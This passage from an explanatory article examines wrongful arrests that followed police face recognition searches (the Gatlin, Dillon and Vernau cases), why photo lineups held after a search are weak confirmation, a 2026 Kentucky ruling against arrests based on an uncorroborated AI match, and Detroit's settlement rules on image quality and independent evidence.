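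These edits add false evidence about the suspect's face, such as a stranger's lips in place of the suspect's own, whereas brightening changes how the recorded pixels look. If the suspect's mouth was open in the original frame, an examiner comparing a candidate with that frame also cannot check the closed mouth that was added.

### Wrongful arrests: the image and the investigation

A poor image can put an innocent person on a candidate list, but an arrest requires further decisions. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis involved both a poor image and failures in those later decisions.

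In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform. The only pictures came from a small camera on the side of a bus. The Washington Post describes the video as blurry, and one attacker wore a hood and a surgical mask that covered part of his face. A detective ran a still of this man through face recognition software, which returned several candidates, including Gatlin. The software's manual says an image "needs to be high quality" to produce accurate candidates, but nothing prevented the search.

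Eight months after the attack, officers showed the guard photos of six men. He had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man and put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile. A detective then encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. His choice was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

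In February 2024, a judge watched a recording of the photo session and ruled that the prosecution could not use the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Gatlin's lawyer had argued that the image was not good enough to search, but the ruling did not settle that question because it concerned the officers' conduct during the session.

Robert Dillon's case in Florida shows how handling can make an image worse. This account is based on the ACLU's complaint on his behalf, so it gives only his side. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach with him. A police officer used a phone to photograph the security video on the restaurant's computer screen. The complaint alleges that the police then searched with these photos rather than a frame exported from the video file. Photographing a screen adds glare, alters the colours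 and loses resolution, and the man's face was already shadowed and turned away from the camera.

A sheriff's sergeant reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match". The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the software had returned or how they had scored. The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the picture. If one in five million photos of strangers would score 93 against that picture, a database the size of FACES would contain about eight such photos.

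The police also had evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. A restaurant manager described the suspect as a regular customer. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. Dillon told the investigator by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the warrant application mentioned none of this, and police never asked for the restaurant's mobile ordering records or checked older video of the regular customer, which might have contained a better picture of him. Officers arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

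Jason Vernau was arrested in Miami after face recognition software correctly identified him as the man in a bank's security video. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque on the same day as a fraud. He spent three days in jail in July 2024. The time of his transaction would have cleared him, but improving the image quality could not have helped.

| Person arrested | Image | Did the software pick the right person? | What could have prevented the arrest |
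|---|---|---|---|
| Gatlin | blurred, with a hood and mask | no | refusing to search; a fair photo session; evidence linking him to the scene |
| Dillon | allegedly phone photos of a screen | no | using the original video; checking the scar, vehicle records and restaurant orders |
| Vernau | clear enough to identify him | yes | checking the time of the transaction |

Better images might have prevented the first two arrests, but only if the real offender was in the database or the software returned no convincing lookalike. Ordinary police work could probably have prevented all three. The Washington Post found the same problem at 15 of the 23 police departments with detailed enough records. These departments had arrested people whom the software had identified, without any independent evidence against them. Most departments keep few records or would not share them, so the proportion may differ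 nationwide.

Face recognition can also lead to sound cases. Police credit it with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Investigators collected phone location data and social media posts as well, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

### Why a photo lineup is weak confirmation

After a face search, a witness's choice from a lineup is not an independent identification, because the software selected the candidate for looking like the offender. Police often treat it as independent. The other photos in the lineup, called fillers, usually show people who resemble the candidate. They may look less like the offender than the candidate does, so even a witness with an accurate memory may pick a candidate who is innocent.

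A witness choosing at random from six photos would pick the candidate about 17% of the time. If the witness instead picks whoever looks most like the person they remember, and the candidate is the closest of the six in nine cases out of ten, the witness will "confirm" 90% of false candidates. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that such a lineup can in effect trick the witness.

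According to the ACLU's complaint, police in the United States have made 15 known wrongful arrests after incorrect face searches, and in more than half of these cases a witness picked the false candidate from a lineup. The true number is probably higher, since police seldom disclose that they used the software.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

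The detective had claimed qualified immunity, which protects US officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right, but Meredith rejected that defence at this stage. He also saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling lets the case proceed, but it does not decide whether he is liable and does not bind judges elsewhere.

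The ruling concerns corroboration, not image quality, so an arrest based on a match alone would face the same objection even if the probe image were as sharp as a passport photo. Image quality can still affect whether a judge signs a warrant, because a judge who knows the image is poor may give the match less weight.

Judges cannot weigh information that police leave out. In its brief in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers says a detective told a judge only that police had "received an identification" of the defendant from a "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between agencies. According to the brief, the detective did not mention that the identification came from a face search, or that the search had returned photos of several people.

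### What Detroit now requires

Detroit's rules are the most detailed of those discussed here. They came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after the Michigan examiner's mistake. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its practices. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them until June 2028.

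The police may run a face search only when investigating certain violent crimes or a first-degree home invasion, so the shoplifting case against Williams would no longer qualify. The other main rules follow a case from the image to the arrest:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before the search | An examiner describes the probe's quality and rejects it if it is unsuitable. |
| After the search | A second examiner and a supervisor must both agree with the lead. |
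| Report | It shows the original and any enhanced probe, and lists defects such as low light, few pixels or a covered face. |
| Lineup | Police need independent, reliable evidence against the candidate first, and cannot use a photo that came from the face search. |
| Arrest or warrant request | Police need further independent evidence. A face match plus a lineup is not enough. |

The report must also state how many other photos of the candidate the database contains and when each was taken. If the database holds six photos of a man and only one resembles the probe, the resemblance may come from the angle or lighting of that photo.

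Police must attach the report to any warrant request that names the candidate, so the judge can see the kind of defects that the application in Dillon's case omitted. The ACLU, which represented Williams, opposes much police use of face recognition but calls these policies "best-in-the-nation" in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024).

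Even Detroit's directive gives no minimum number of pixels between the eyes, maximum head angle or share of the face that must be visible, so the examiner decides what "unsuitable" means. According to the ACLU's complaint, Jacksonville Beach's written policy had no procedure for judging probe quality. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires software that NIST has evaluated and leaves a blank for each agency to fill in a minimum accuracy. A high minimum would not show how the software performs on a hooded face filmed from a bus.

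A department could set its own minimum image quality by testing old security images of people it has identified by other means. It would search for each person in its full database and record the face size, head angle and covered area at which the right person usually drops off the candidate list. It should also search for people who are not in the database, to see how convincing the false candidates look to its examiners. It would then return images that fail these limits to the investigator without a list of names.
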